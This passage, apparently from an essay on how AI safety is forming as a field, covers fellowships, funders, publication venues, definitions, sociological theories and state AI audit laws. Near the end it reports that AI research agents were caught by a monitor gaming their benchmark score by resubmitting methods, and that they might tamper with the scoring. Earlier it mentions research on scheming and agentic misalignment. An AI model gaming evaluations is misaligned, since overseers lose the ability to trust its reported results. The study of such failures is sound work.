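Fellowships also depend on universities to educate their applicants. About 98 per cent of applicants to the sixth to ninth cohorts had been to college, and the share at doctoral level rose from 20 to 28 per cent. Most newcomers therefore learned another discipline's methods and standards before they applied.

### What a fellowship certifies

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about whom they wanted to hire. They most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a researcher whose judgment they knew, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. Ordinary academic references helped little because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

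Employers were cautious about hiring beginners because they had too few senior researchers to supervise them. A mentor at Anthropic or a well-known non-profit who has worked with a fellow for three months can tell employers how fast she works, whether she picks good problems and how much help she needs. Employers can't learn this from her degree certificate, and they may never have heard of her academic supervisor.

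Former fellows also value the contacts and reputation that MATS gives them. In a 2025 survey by MATS, 32 said it improved their research or technical skills, 30 that it strengthened their résumé, 24 that it gave them professional connections and 21 that it led to a reference from a mentor. Answering was voluntary, so satisfied alumni are probably overrepresented.

A doctorate is better evidence that someone can sustain a difficult project for years. Some of the employers MATS interviewed said three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who worked well only under close supervision. A doctorate also carries weight with people who have never met the supervisor. Universities normally require one for a professorship, and some government jobs require particular degrees.

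Ryan Kidd of MATS doesn't believe AI safety researchers need a PhD. Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists fellowships and other ways into the field, and notes that most of them explicitly don't require a PhD. Skipping the PhD lets people start work sooner, which matters to those who expect dangerous AI within a few years. But if the best newcomers skip it, universities that want to appoint professors of AI safety will have fewer candidates.

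There may also be more fellows than jobs. One estimate from April 2026 was that about 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete technical research fellowships that year, roughly twice the estimated size of the whole field in 2025. Some fellows attend part-time and some probably attend more than one programme, so the excess is smaller than these figures suggest. MATS says that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency or security, but its graduates are probably more likely than most fellows to find such work. Employers interviewed by MATS expected to need fewer junior researchers within two to five years, as AI systems take over more of the routine technical work.

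AI companies can use fellowships to recruit. More than 40 per cent of the first cohort of Anthropic's own fellowship later joined the company full-time. The fellowship lets Anthropic see how people work before hiring them, and it gives fellows a reference from the employer they may most want to join.

### Donors, governments and investors

The field's best-known donor is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025. Transformer reports that Coefficient gave more than $205 million between January 2024 and late 2025, or roughly $100 million a year, to recipients "navigating transformative AI", including non-profits, universities and individual researchers. Transformer gives no breakdown, so it isn't clear how much went to permanent university posts.

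The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. It still criticises how closely donors and researchers are connected, so the funding doesn't seem to have bought favourable coverage. Many of the donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. These donors began supporting work on AI risk when few others would.

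MATS says it could not run its upcoming programmes without donations from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. The same small group of donors therefore pays for much of the training and many of the jobs that follow. If they cut back together, non-profits would hire fewer people just as the fellowships lost funding.

Governments pay for some of the work. Britain funds the AI Security Institute as well as York's doctoral students. The September 2025 estimate put the institute's technical staff at about 50, more than any other organisation listed. In the United States, according to Transformer, federal research agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so most groups turn to private donors.

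Investors have put far larger sums into companies that promise safe AI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded one of these companies, Safe Superintelligence, in 2024. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a report in *The Economist* that it has raised $8 billion. That is almost forty times the sum Transformer reports for Coefficient Giving. However, the company's only planned product is a superintelligence, an AI system that surpasses people at a broad range of intellectual tasks. The total doesn't show how much will go to safety research and how much to making the system more capable.

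A company can also close a research team soon after opening it, which universities rarely do with departments. In 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised 20 per cent of its computing power for safety research. Within a year both men had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team, as Mint reports.

### Working with company models

Few researchers outside the large companies can train a model like theirs. Transformer estimated that training one in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised processors and hundreds of millions of dollars. "Computer science in academia is not structured to support that," said Adam Gleave, who founded the non-profit FAR.AI. Academics can still experiment on smaller models, but they may not know whether their results hold for the most advanced ones.

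Researchers can do some kinds of safety work only inside a company. For example, an engineer trying to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions must avoid making it worse at coding, less accurate or less willing to follow harmless requests, and she needs the company's own system to check whether she has succeeded. The employers MATS interviewed said that companies usually fill these jobs with engineers who already work there. A fellowship is therefore of limited help in getting them, even if it is very useful for getting research posts.

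Krueger told Transformer that many researchers think they must join a company to study the best models. Some employees say they have little more access than academics do, so this belief may draw more people away from universities than the difference in access justifies. Higher salaries also draw people to companies. The average stipend for a doctoral student in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

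Companies may also influence what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for anything that might embarrass the company. Most of their comments concerned appearances rather than the quality of the research. He said this affected which projects people started, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper the company may block. A former researcher there said optimistic claims about AI were held to a much lower standard than warnings about it.

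This testimony is anonymous and concerns one company. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, felt fairly well protected from commercial pressure there, though he suspects such protection would be harder to get now. Companies do publish some unwelcome results. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's first fellows produced papers, on topics including agentic misalignment, in which a model chooses harmful ways to pursue a task. But outsiders can't see which projects researchers abandoned because they expected a refusal.

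Some academics have benefited from corporate and donor interest in AI safety. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies how language models work internally, calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and says that academia has no shortage of students. In a 2024 paper, she and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that academics who study language were taking up mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, partly because students needed advisors and funders needed grant recipients.

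Not everyone thinks the topic deserves so much attention. Some language researchers complain that newcomers rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with earlier work. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. The week Transformer's article appeared, Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some of its work on the topic, though a doctoral student who had just chosen it for her thesis would still have several years to go.

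## Where AI safety work is published and who judges it

An AI safety researcher can publish the same result in several places, and different people will judge it in each. Suppose she finds that a language model behaves better when its situation looks like a test. She can describe the experiment on an online forum that evening, post a preprint the next week and submit the paper to a machine learning conference in the autumn. If she works at a company, its staff may want to read everything before she publishes it.

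| Where she publishes | Who judges the work | What she gains if they like it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning conference | Referees, mostly machine learning researchers | A publication that universities recognise |
| Preprint | Readers, after it appears | Attention and citations |
| Company report | The company's own staff | A large audience |
| LessWrong | Moderators at first, then readers who vote | Standing on the forum |
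| Alignment Forum | Existing members, who decide whom to trust | Specialist readers |
| IASEAI conference | Referees for a conference on both safety and ethics | A publication in its proceedings |

Some conferences have made room for AI safety. AAAI, a scholarly society for artificial intelligence, gave alignment its own track at its 2026 conference. Papers were due by 1 August 2025 and final decisions on 8 November, just over three months later. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, finds such waits too long. He told the publication Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world".

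Researchers can post preprints without waiting for peer review. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI thinks researchers have less reason to publish at conferences if their influence depends mostly on how many likes they get on Twitter.

Many alignment researchers post their work first on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in clear reasoning and the future of AI. According to *From Paperclips to Bombs*, moderators read every newcomer's first contribution. Readers vote on posts, and votes from people with a better record on the site count for more. The Alignment Forum is a more selective offshoot. Its founders thought an online forum could review work faster and more thoroughly than a journal. Even researchers employed in alignment must earn the trust of existing members to join, for instance by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong.

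The forum's members therefore grant recognition by their own standards, as Whitley's theory requires. But he also thought recognition must lead to jobs. A non-profit may well hire someone because its staff admire her posts, but a university hiring committee probably won't have read them.

In 2023 David Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding machine learning venues. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. He also warned on LessWrong that some established academics think the site's users are confident about things they know little about.

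### A journal for alignment

Some researchers have wanted an AI alignment journal for years. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, a proposal on the Alignment Forum, led to an argument about whether referees give useful advice. One commenter, who had published several physics papers, said the only useful thing a referee had ever done was point out a typo.

MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) announced in *An Alignment Journal* that they were starting a journal for alignment research. According to a later post with the same title, they think workshops are expensive to attend and don't provide formal publications that help a career. They also think forum posts appear quickly, but that experts rarely examine any except the most popular. The founders plan to pay reviewers, who will also write an abstract for each accepted paper, and they eventually want to publish papers about a month after submission.

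By early autumn 2026, *The Alignment Journal* was inviting selected authors to submit work and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its senior editors include professors at MIT and Stanford as well as researchers at non-profits. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pays for its first year, with additional funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is also a MATS donor.

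The journal's scope is narrow. A paper's main claim, like a theorem, should still matter without "any particular model, dataset, or benchmark." The editors expect to reject most benchmark papers without review, along with tests of dangerous capabilities that add nothing to theory and interpretability papers that only report what someone found in a model. For now, they are also unlikely to review work on ethics or governance. A researcher who tests new models for a government institute could therefore work full-time on AI safety and have little to submit to the journal.

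One commenter on the first announcement thought "theoretical AI safety" would describe the journal better than "alignment". When asked about speculative philosophy, Riedel replied that seeming even slightly soft could hurt a new journal in a field with "contentious boundaries". The founders of strategic management had a similar worry and adopted the methods of more respected fields. It is too early to say whether university committees will respect the journal.

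### What conference papers can show

Researchers who measure AI safety through formal publications have to decide which papers belong to it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, tried this in the early 2020s. It used a map that groups research papers into clusters according to which papers cite one another. It then looked for clusters on three topics:

- robustness, which concerns systems that usually work but fail in unusual conditions or under attack;
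- interpretability, which concerns what happens inside a model;
- reward learning, in which a system learns what people want instead of following a goal that a programmer has written down.

CSET described AI safety as emerging within machine learning, partly because the topics it chose left out legal, political and social research. Many machine learning researchers would study robustness even if they had never worried about advanced AI.

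In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller asked how often AI safety researchers write papers with AI ethics researchers. AI ethics deals mainly with the harm AI already does, such as unfair decisions about loans or jobs. The study appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and in July 2026 in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which aims to bring the two groups together.

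They began with 102,329 papers from twelve machine learning, language and specialist conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A language model then read the titles and abstracts and removed papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. When two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, they agreed with it 91 and 94 per cent of the time. Each remaining paper received a score:

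safety score = safety keywords ÷ (safety keywords + ethics keywords).

A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75 and count as mixed. 2,874 papers had only safety keywords, 2,959 had only ethics keywords and 609 had both. The safety list includes "power-seeking" but also "explainability" and "testing", so it covers much of ordinary machine learning.

Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They report that 83.1 per cent of the links joined people in the same field, and conclude that the two fields are deeply divided.

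The figure probably exaggerates the division. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had used both kinds of keyword. Under the scoring rule, an author with only safety keywords can't have written a paper with someone who has only ethics keywords, because their joint paper would count towards both scores. The published percentages are consistent with each other if the calculation assigned every mixed author to one side. Co-authors will also tend to get the same label because they share papers.

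The study also measured the distance between authors. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Carla, then Ana and Carla are two steps apart. In a second version, the length of each step is one divided by the number of papers the two people have written together, so frequent co-authors are closer. The table shows the percentage of author pairs connected within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
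|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 23.6 | 15.0 | 16.9 |
| 7 | 40.0 | 29.5 | 33.8 |

Fewer safety–ethics pairs were connected within five steps than the roughly 21.5 per cent expected if the labels had been random, so there is some separation between the two fields. But these pairs were more likely to be connected within five steps than pairs of ethics researchers were. At seven steps, the difference between mixed pairs and pairs from the same field was no longer statistically significant.

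Roytburg and Miller also stress that the two groups are connected largely through a few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest chains between the groups. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when the group labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration seems to reflect research collaboration in general, where a few prolific people are connected to many others.

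The study compares safety with ethics, so it doesn't measure how far safety researchers are from the rest of machine learning. It also leaves out preprints, forum posts, company reports and journals, where some of the most distinctive safety work appears. Of the papers it does cover, about 77 per cent came from general machine learning and language conferences, and the rest from three specialist ones. At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, nearly 7 per cent of all papers were about safety or ethics. Machine learning and language researchers therefore probably referee most of the formally published work in both fields.

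### An "epistemic community"

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues looked closely at some of the places that conference counts miss. In "Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" (2024), they argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the distant future have formed an "epistemic community". By this they mean a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed worked with some of her co-authors, lists the four sites they studied:

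- Online community-building includes forums and career advice. A student who reads about AI risk can find people there who will tell her which jobs might reduce it.
- AI forecasting produces estimates of when advanced systems will arrive and how dangerous they may be. Short estimates give people a reason to join quickly.
- AI safety research turns the community's concerns into technical problems.
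- Prize competitions pay people to work on questions that the sponsors consider important. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which a cryptocurrency billionaire financed, offered large prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI.

Ahmed and colleagues think these activities reinforce one another. A student who takes a forecast seriously may choose safety research, post her results on a forum and later advise other students. Members also work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas reach people who have never read the forums.

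Drawing on the study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that safety researchers publish their materials and disclose how they tested their claims, so that outsiders don't have to rely on reputations within a close-knit group.

The people Ahmed and colleagues describe have said little in reply. When someone posted the paper's abstract on LessWrong, the few comments were mostly about how hard it was to read. In other discussions, some researchers have defended relying on personal contacts. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently chose people for a new team, told Transformer that he has to vet a stranger but can message someone he knows. Recruiting acquaintances is a reasonable way to fill a post quickly, but it gives outsiders no reason to trust the team's results.

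The founders of the alignment journal came closer to accepting the description. A reader complained that they had assumed LessWrong's view of the world in their announcement and might put off other academics. One founder replied that they weren't deliberately writing for LessWrong and that "it's just how we tend to talk".

However, one would expect to find effective altruists at the four sites. A study that began with university laboratories working on robustness might have found people who share few of these beliefs. So Ahmed and colleagues have good evidence that the community exists, but weaker evidence that it includes everyone who works on AI safety.

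The study appeared in a special issue on AI and power of *First Monday*, an online journal about the internet. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) quotes the issue's editors, who argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in computer science publications. Critics of AI safety, like many people in the field, have reasons to publish where machine learning researchers won't judge their work.

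Some criticism has come from researchers who take the risks seriously. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers had read too much into the animals' signs. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a small, overlapping group writes most of the papers on scheming, and that people who already expect dangerous AI may be too quick to see it. One remedy would be referees from outside the group who know enough to find the mistakes.

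### Who gets credit for interpretability?

Natural language processing researchers had studied their models' internals for years before mechanistic interpretability became popular in AI safety, which helps explain why they complain that newcomers rediscover known methods. The name is also disputed. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe's 2024 paper explains that "mechanistic" can mean research that makes causal claims, any study of a model's internals, or the work of a particular group of people. Using the word in this last sense is boundary work, because it separates people more than methods.

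The language researchers can point to a mistake that referees from their older field would probably catch. In the late 2010s many of them trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict grammatical features from the numbers inside a model. They learned that a probe can find information that the model never uses. A newcomer who doesn't know this might train a probe to detect lies, find that it works, and wrongly conclude that it shows how the model decides to lie.

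The newer researchers, who work on mechanistic interpretability, can answer that they have a different aim. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that older work on explaining models often showed only which parts of an input most affected the output. Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain more fully how the model gets from input to output.

AI safety researchers also have good reasons to publish before peer review. Some overworked referees now have ChatGPT write their reviews, a practice the machine learning conference ICML has condemned. On a forum, knowledgeable readers may find an error within days. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they don't have time to write papers.

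This is a better reason to publish early than to ignore earlier work. A researcher can spend a few days reading about probes and still post her results long before a conference would accept them. But the language researchers' complaint would be more convincing if someone had counted how often newcomers repeat old results. Without a count, it is hard to know whether the failure is common or limited to a few irritating cases.

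### What counts as AI safety?

*A tale of two research communities* (University of York, 2020) describes two groups that were already using the name "AI safety". Safety engineers set requirements for a system such as a self-driving car, then collect evidence that it meets them. The newer, longtermist group worried about machines that might become more intelligent than people. The post's author, who had worked with the engineers and was moving into alignment, thought each group could learn from the other.

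Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for a definition that would include both groups and much of AI ethics. Under their "Safety Conception", a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They compare this with a "Catastrophic Conception", which covers mainly catastrophic harm from future systems, and an "Engineering Conception", which requires the methods of safety engineering. The table applies the three definitions to some examples.

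| Research project | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing racial bias in a hiring system | Yes | No | Only if it uses engineering methods |
| Arguing that advanced AI would seek power | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finding out when a driving system fails in fog | Yes | No | Yes |
| Designing a licence for very large models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Using AI to give citizens a new way to be heard | No | No | No |

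Harding and Kirk-Giannini think a good definition of AI safety should explain what existing safety research has in common and help reduce harm. The Engineering Conception does badly on the first criterion because it leaves out philosophical arguments that started much of the field. The Catastrophic Conception makes it easier to overlook people who study bias or privacy when governments ask for advice about AI safety.

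Safety engineers can reply that methods matter because good intentions don't make a system safe. They have long experience identifying hazards, estimating how likely each is and deciding what to do about it. People who focus on catastrophe can say that a definition covering every harm doesn't help them decide what to work on first, and that a biased hiring system and the loss of human control call for very different research.

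Many AI ethics researchers might not want to join AI safety. They often ask who should have power over a system and what its owners owe the people it has wronged, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that such questions aren't mainly about reducing harm. Some ethics researchers also think that talk of distant catastrophe takes money and attention from people AI is harming now. Safety researchers sometimes object that a demand for justice is hard to translate into changes to a model. A shared name would not settle either complaint, and ethics researchers could reasonably suspect that safety researchers, who have more funding, would set the priorities.

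*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) rejects the idea of two opposing camps. The large number of mixed authors in *Mind the Gap!* gives this view some support.

The definition also changes how large the field is and who appears to control it. Under the Safety Conception, most of the 6,442 conference papers would probably count, and machine learning and language researchers would have judged most of those. If only work on catastrophic risk counts, the field is much smaller, and forums, non-profits and a few companies have much more say in whose work is recognized.

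## What each theory predicts for AI safety

Abbott, Turner, Whitley, and Frickel and Gross developed their theories by studying other fields, so the predictions below are inferences, and the theorists might reject some of them. The predictions describe AI safety in 2040, so that they can be checked.

### Computer science takes over

Abbott's account of academic jobs suggests that computer science will absorb AI safety. AI safety has no departments, so students who want professorships have to choose topics that appeal to computer science departments. Other computer scientists can take up safety problems while they are popular and drop them later. By 2040, AI safety would be an ordinary topic in computer science, with a chapter in the textbooks, and few academics would call it a separate field.

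The weakest step is the assumption that AI safety deals with a single problem. If hospitals, banks and armies all come to rely on AI, preventing harm from it could be as broad and permanent a task as preventing crime. Criminology got its own departments, so AI safety might too. Computer scientists also have little use for research on treaties or liability, so lawyers and political scientists might take that part, and absorption would then split the field.

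Machine learning has already absorbed at least one idea from AI safety, learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used the method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. They saw the method as a step towards systems that pursue what people actually want. Other researchers had already trained robots and software from human ratings, so AI safety deserves only part of the credit.

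OpenAI later used the method to make language models follow instructions, and it became standard practice after ChatGPT succeeded. Meta collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons for its model Llama 2-Chat, according to Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). An engineer can now use the method every day without thinking of it as safety research.

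This resembles Abbott's description of how a winning camp takes up another camp's ideas. Developers kept the part that makes chatbots more useful. Some of the method's inventors also wanted to know how people could judge a system that understands more than they do, but the method doesn't solve that problem because it relies on people's judgments. However, the case doesn't support Abbott's explanation of why ideas move, since academic jobs had little to do with the outcome. Companies adopted the method because it improved their products, and its inventors did not lose their posts to anyone.

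Concepts may have moved in the same way. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, an online post by someone who worked at OpenAI, gives the example of situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it. This concept once did not fit how machine learning researchers thought, because they described an AI system mainly by the reward it was trained to obtain. The post argues that they have since adopted it without working out how it fits with their other ideas.

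### Sponsors keep the field outside universities

Turner's account gives AI safety a better chance of remaining separate, because non-profits, companies and government institutes don't depend on students. As long as someone pays for the results, the field can continue as oceanography did at Woods Hole. If Turner is right, most AI safety researchers in 2040 would still work outside universities, and those with doctorates would have earned them in other subjects.

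The prediction says nothing about how long sponsors will pay, which is a serious gap when so few donors support the non-profits.

Fellowships make the field look a little more like one of Turner's cartels. A fairly small group of employers hires people trained by MATS and similar programmes, and some of those people later become mentors. If employers began to require a fellowship, AI safety could have a closed job market without any academic departments. Turner would presumably not call this a discipline, because his definition requires degrees, but outsiders might find it just as hard to get work as in a discipline.

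### Companies decide what is worth studying

Whitley would focus on whose good opinion researchers need more than on where they work. A researcher who needs the most advanced models must join a company or persuade its staff that her question matters. If she succeeds, her results will be more relevant to current systems, which helps her reputation with everyone else. On his theory, AI safety researchers in 2040 would mostly study problems that companies consider important, even if many of them worked at universities.

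How far this goes depends on how much research needs company equipment. Most of Chen and colleagues' experiments at Anthropic used small models that anyone can download, and each training run took about 30 minutes on one processor, so a university could run them. But their most realistic test used an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which outsiders can't normally obtain. Theorists may not need a model, so they could keep their own standards as long as non-profits or universities continued to hire people whom other theorists admire.

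### Prestige, recruits and an appealing message

AI safety didn't begin as Frickel and Gross would expect. Transformer traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago and had no university post or degree. He attracted readers with essays and a long Harry Potter fan fiction, which many prominent researchers say influenced their decision to join the field. Until recently, most academics considered the field "very fringe", David Krueger said. Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

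Eminent computer scientists joined later. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, became well known in 2023 for their warnings about AI. Frickel and Gross could say that the real movement began when such people joined, but choosing the starting date after seeing who joined would make their claim about high-status founders impossible to disprove.

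Their other propositions concern success, and AI safety now does well on most of them. It has famous supporters, paid jobs and many fellowships where it can find recruits, although it has few doctoral programmes. This suggests that the field will last. The proposition about framing predicts that researchers who describe safety as a way to make systems reliable will win more computer science posts than equally productive researchers who talk about human extinction, because other computer scientists already care about reliability. Someone could test this by collecting job applicants' research statements now and checking in 2040 who got the posts.

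People in AI safety have known about this theory since at least 2014, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published an interview with Frickel by Muehlhauser, then its director. Muehlhauser asked who outside sociology might use the research. Frickel, who did not mention AI in the interview, answered that the theory could be seen as a recipe for changing a field, but that this "product" was "still under development". He thought its most likely users were academics who wanted to change the direction of their own field.

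Frickel also told him that scientists tend to believe, mostly wrongly, that the best new ideas drive science. In his view, ideas win when their supporters build alliances and organise against opponents. In the American debate about climate change, for example, he thought deniers had understood this before the scientists did.

Frickel was also curious whether new fields arrive in waves, as protests do. Social psychology and criminology appeared in the 1930s, and universities began many programmes in women's studies and African American studies in the 1970s. He stressed that these examples were far from a proper survey. If there are such waves, AI safety's chances may depend partly on whether universities are willing at the time to create new programmes of any kind. Muehlhauser later directed grants for AI governance at Open Philanthropy, but the interview alone doesn't show that anybody followed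 Frickel's recipe.

### What would count against the predictions

| Theory | Prediction for 2040 | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Abbott | Computer science departments employ most of the academics who do technical safety research and judge them by computer science's standards | Twenty or more universities have AI safety departments that hire one another's graduates |
| Turner | Most safety researchers work outside universities, provided sponsors still pay | Sponsors pay as much as before, but institutes outside universities shrink and their staff move into departments |
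| Whitley | Researchers mostly study what the owners of the most advanced models value | Researchers without access to those models choose the problems, and company researchers follow them |
| Frickel and Gross | Groups with eminent supporters, jobs, recruits and an appealing message win lasting posts | Groups without these advantages in 2026 do equally well |

Abbott's and Turner's predictions could both come true, since one is about academics and the other is mostly about researchers outside universities. They would conflict if the outside researchers kept their own problems and standards for decades. That would not surprise Turner, but Abbott would have to explain why people whose knowledge is tied to one problem had not lost out to computer scientists, who could offer sponsors more general methods.

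### A profession without a discipline

AI safety could also become a profession, with paid work that the law recognises but no university departments. Britain, for example, has had chartered accountants since 1854, and for about a century most of them trained in firms rather than at universities. Two American states have passed laws that could give some AI safety specialists similar work.

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit rule in the law, SB 315, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. From 2028 these companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also hire an outside auditor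 every year to check that they comply. Catastrophic risks include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. A company that skips the audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must have access to all the material they reasonably need, though a company may forbid them to copy it or take notes. The company can't make their fee depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditors must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any important lapses, and assess its internal controls. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of their report.

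California's AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, regulates AI auditors. According to the text on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not check their own work or assign anyone to an audit who had a major role in its subject as an employee of the audited company during the previous 12 months.

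In Abbott's terms, both laws create legal jurisdiction, but neither gives it to AI safety researchers. Illinois guarantees paid work for auditors, but they don't have to be safety experts, only to have experience "employing or contracting with" such experts. California keeps out people who haven't registered, but applicants need no particular degree or examination. They pay a fee and supply information, including a description of their methods and any relevant certificates they hold.

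Accountants are well placed to compete for this work. An auditor in Illinois will mostly check whether a company has followed its own procedures, which is closer to what accountants already do than to testing whether a model lies. California also accepts licensed accountants' existing professional standards in place of its own rules on audit reports and independence. If the state finds that an accountant has broken the law, it must refer her to the accountancy board for investigation, and AI safety has no comparable body.

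Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns developers that qualified auditors may be scarce at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. It suggests that developers also consider cybersecurity auditors. An accounting firm might sign the report and pay safety researchers to advise it. Abbott would call this subordination if the accountants directed the researchers' work. It would be a division of labour if the accountants checked the paperwork and an independent safety group tested the models.

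Audit reports under the Illinois law may show which happens. Each report must name the people who worked on it and carry the lead auditor's signature. Unless companies redact the names, anyone will be able to count how many lead auditors came from accounting firms and how many from AI safety organisations.

The audits alone are unlikely to support a large profession. If ten companies had to be audited and each audit took 20 people a full year, that would make 200 jobs, many of which would go to accountants and lawyers. The number would grow if other states copied Illinois or extended audits to hospitals and banks that use AI.

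### If AI systems do the research

All these predictions assume that people do the research and need jobs. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues said that a shortage of human researchers was slowing progress in alignment, and reported that AI agents had outperformed people on one research problem. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues tested such agents on ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests.

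Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared the results. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions. For each benchmark, or standard test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score).

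A model that rises from 0.40 to 0.85 has closed 75 per cent of its gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. Because that mean is zero if any share is zero, they couldn't succeed by doing well on one test and ignoring another.

The agents' methods reduced all ten failures, closing between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap according to Anthropic, and improved results on a test the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 people with AI safety experience had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the people.

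The comparison favours the agents. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure, and the best of 150 noisy scores is partly luck. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers 20 per cent, but the human figure is an average over six people. The agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. Anthropic sells the model that did the work, so other groups should repeat the study. Anthropic has published its code, which makes this easier.

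Even so, the results are a problem for theories that rely on job markets. An AI agent has no career reason to avoid a topic that computer scientists dislike, yet the agents mostly followed the published literature. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used one known technique, training a model on its own better answers. Machine learning could therefore absorb automated safety research without hiring anybody, because the agents learn from its papers.

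Whitley's account may hold up better than the others, because somebody still has to decide which results matter. In this study, people chose the failures and the benchmarks. The 30 groups of agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than the 30 that chose their own direction. If that holds more widely, influence will pass from people who propose methods to those who write the benchmarks and own the models.

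A good benchmark makes alignment research easier to hand over, much as written rules did for library cataloguing. Work that nobody knows how to score is the least likely to be handed over. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to such work. They cite a 2026 paper by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated research is dangerous where people can't reliably spot its mistakes. Agents also can't work on a failure that is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

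The study also did not show that the improvements would survive further training. A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. The researchers warn that an agent that pursued a high score more aggressively might tamper with the scoring.

People may therefore keep the harder jobs for some time. But researchers usually gain experience in easier ones, such as running experiments that somebody else designed. If companies give those to AI agents, the field will have fewer ways to train the people who are supposed to check the agents' work.

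### Should AI safety remain separate?

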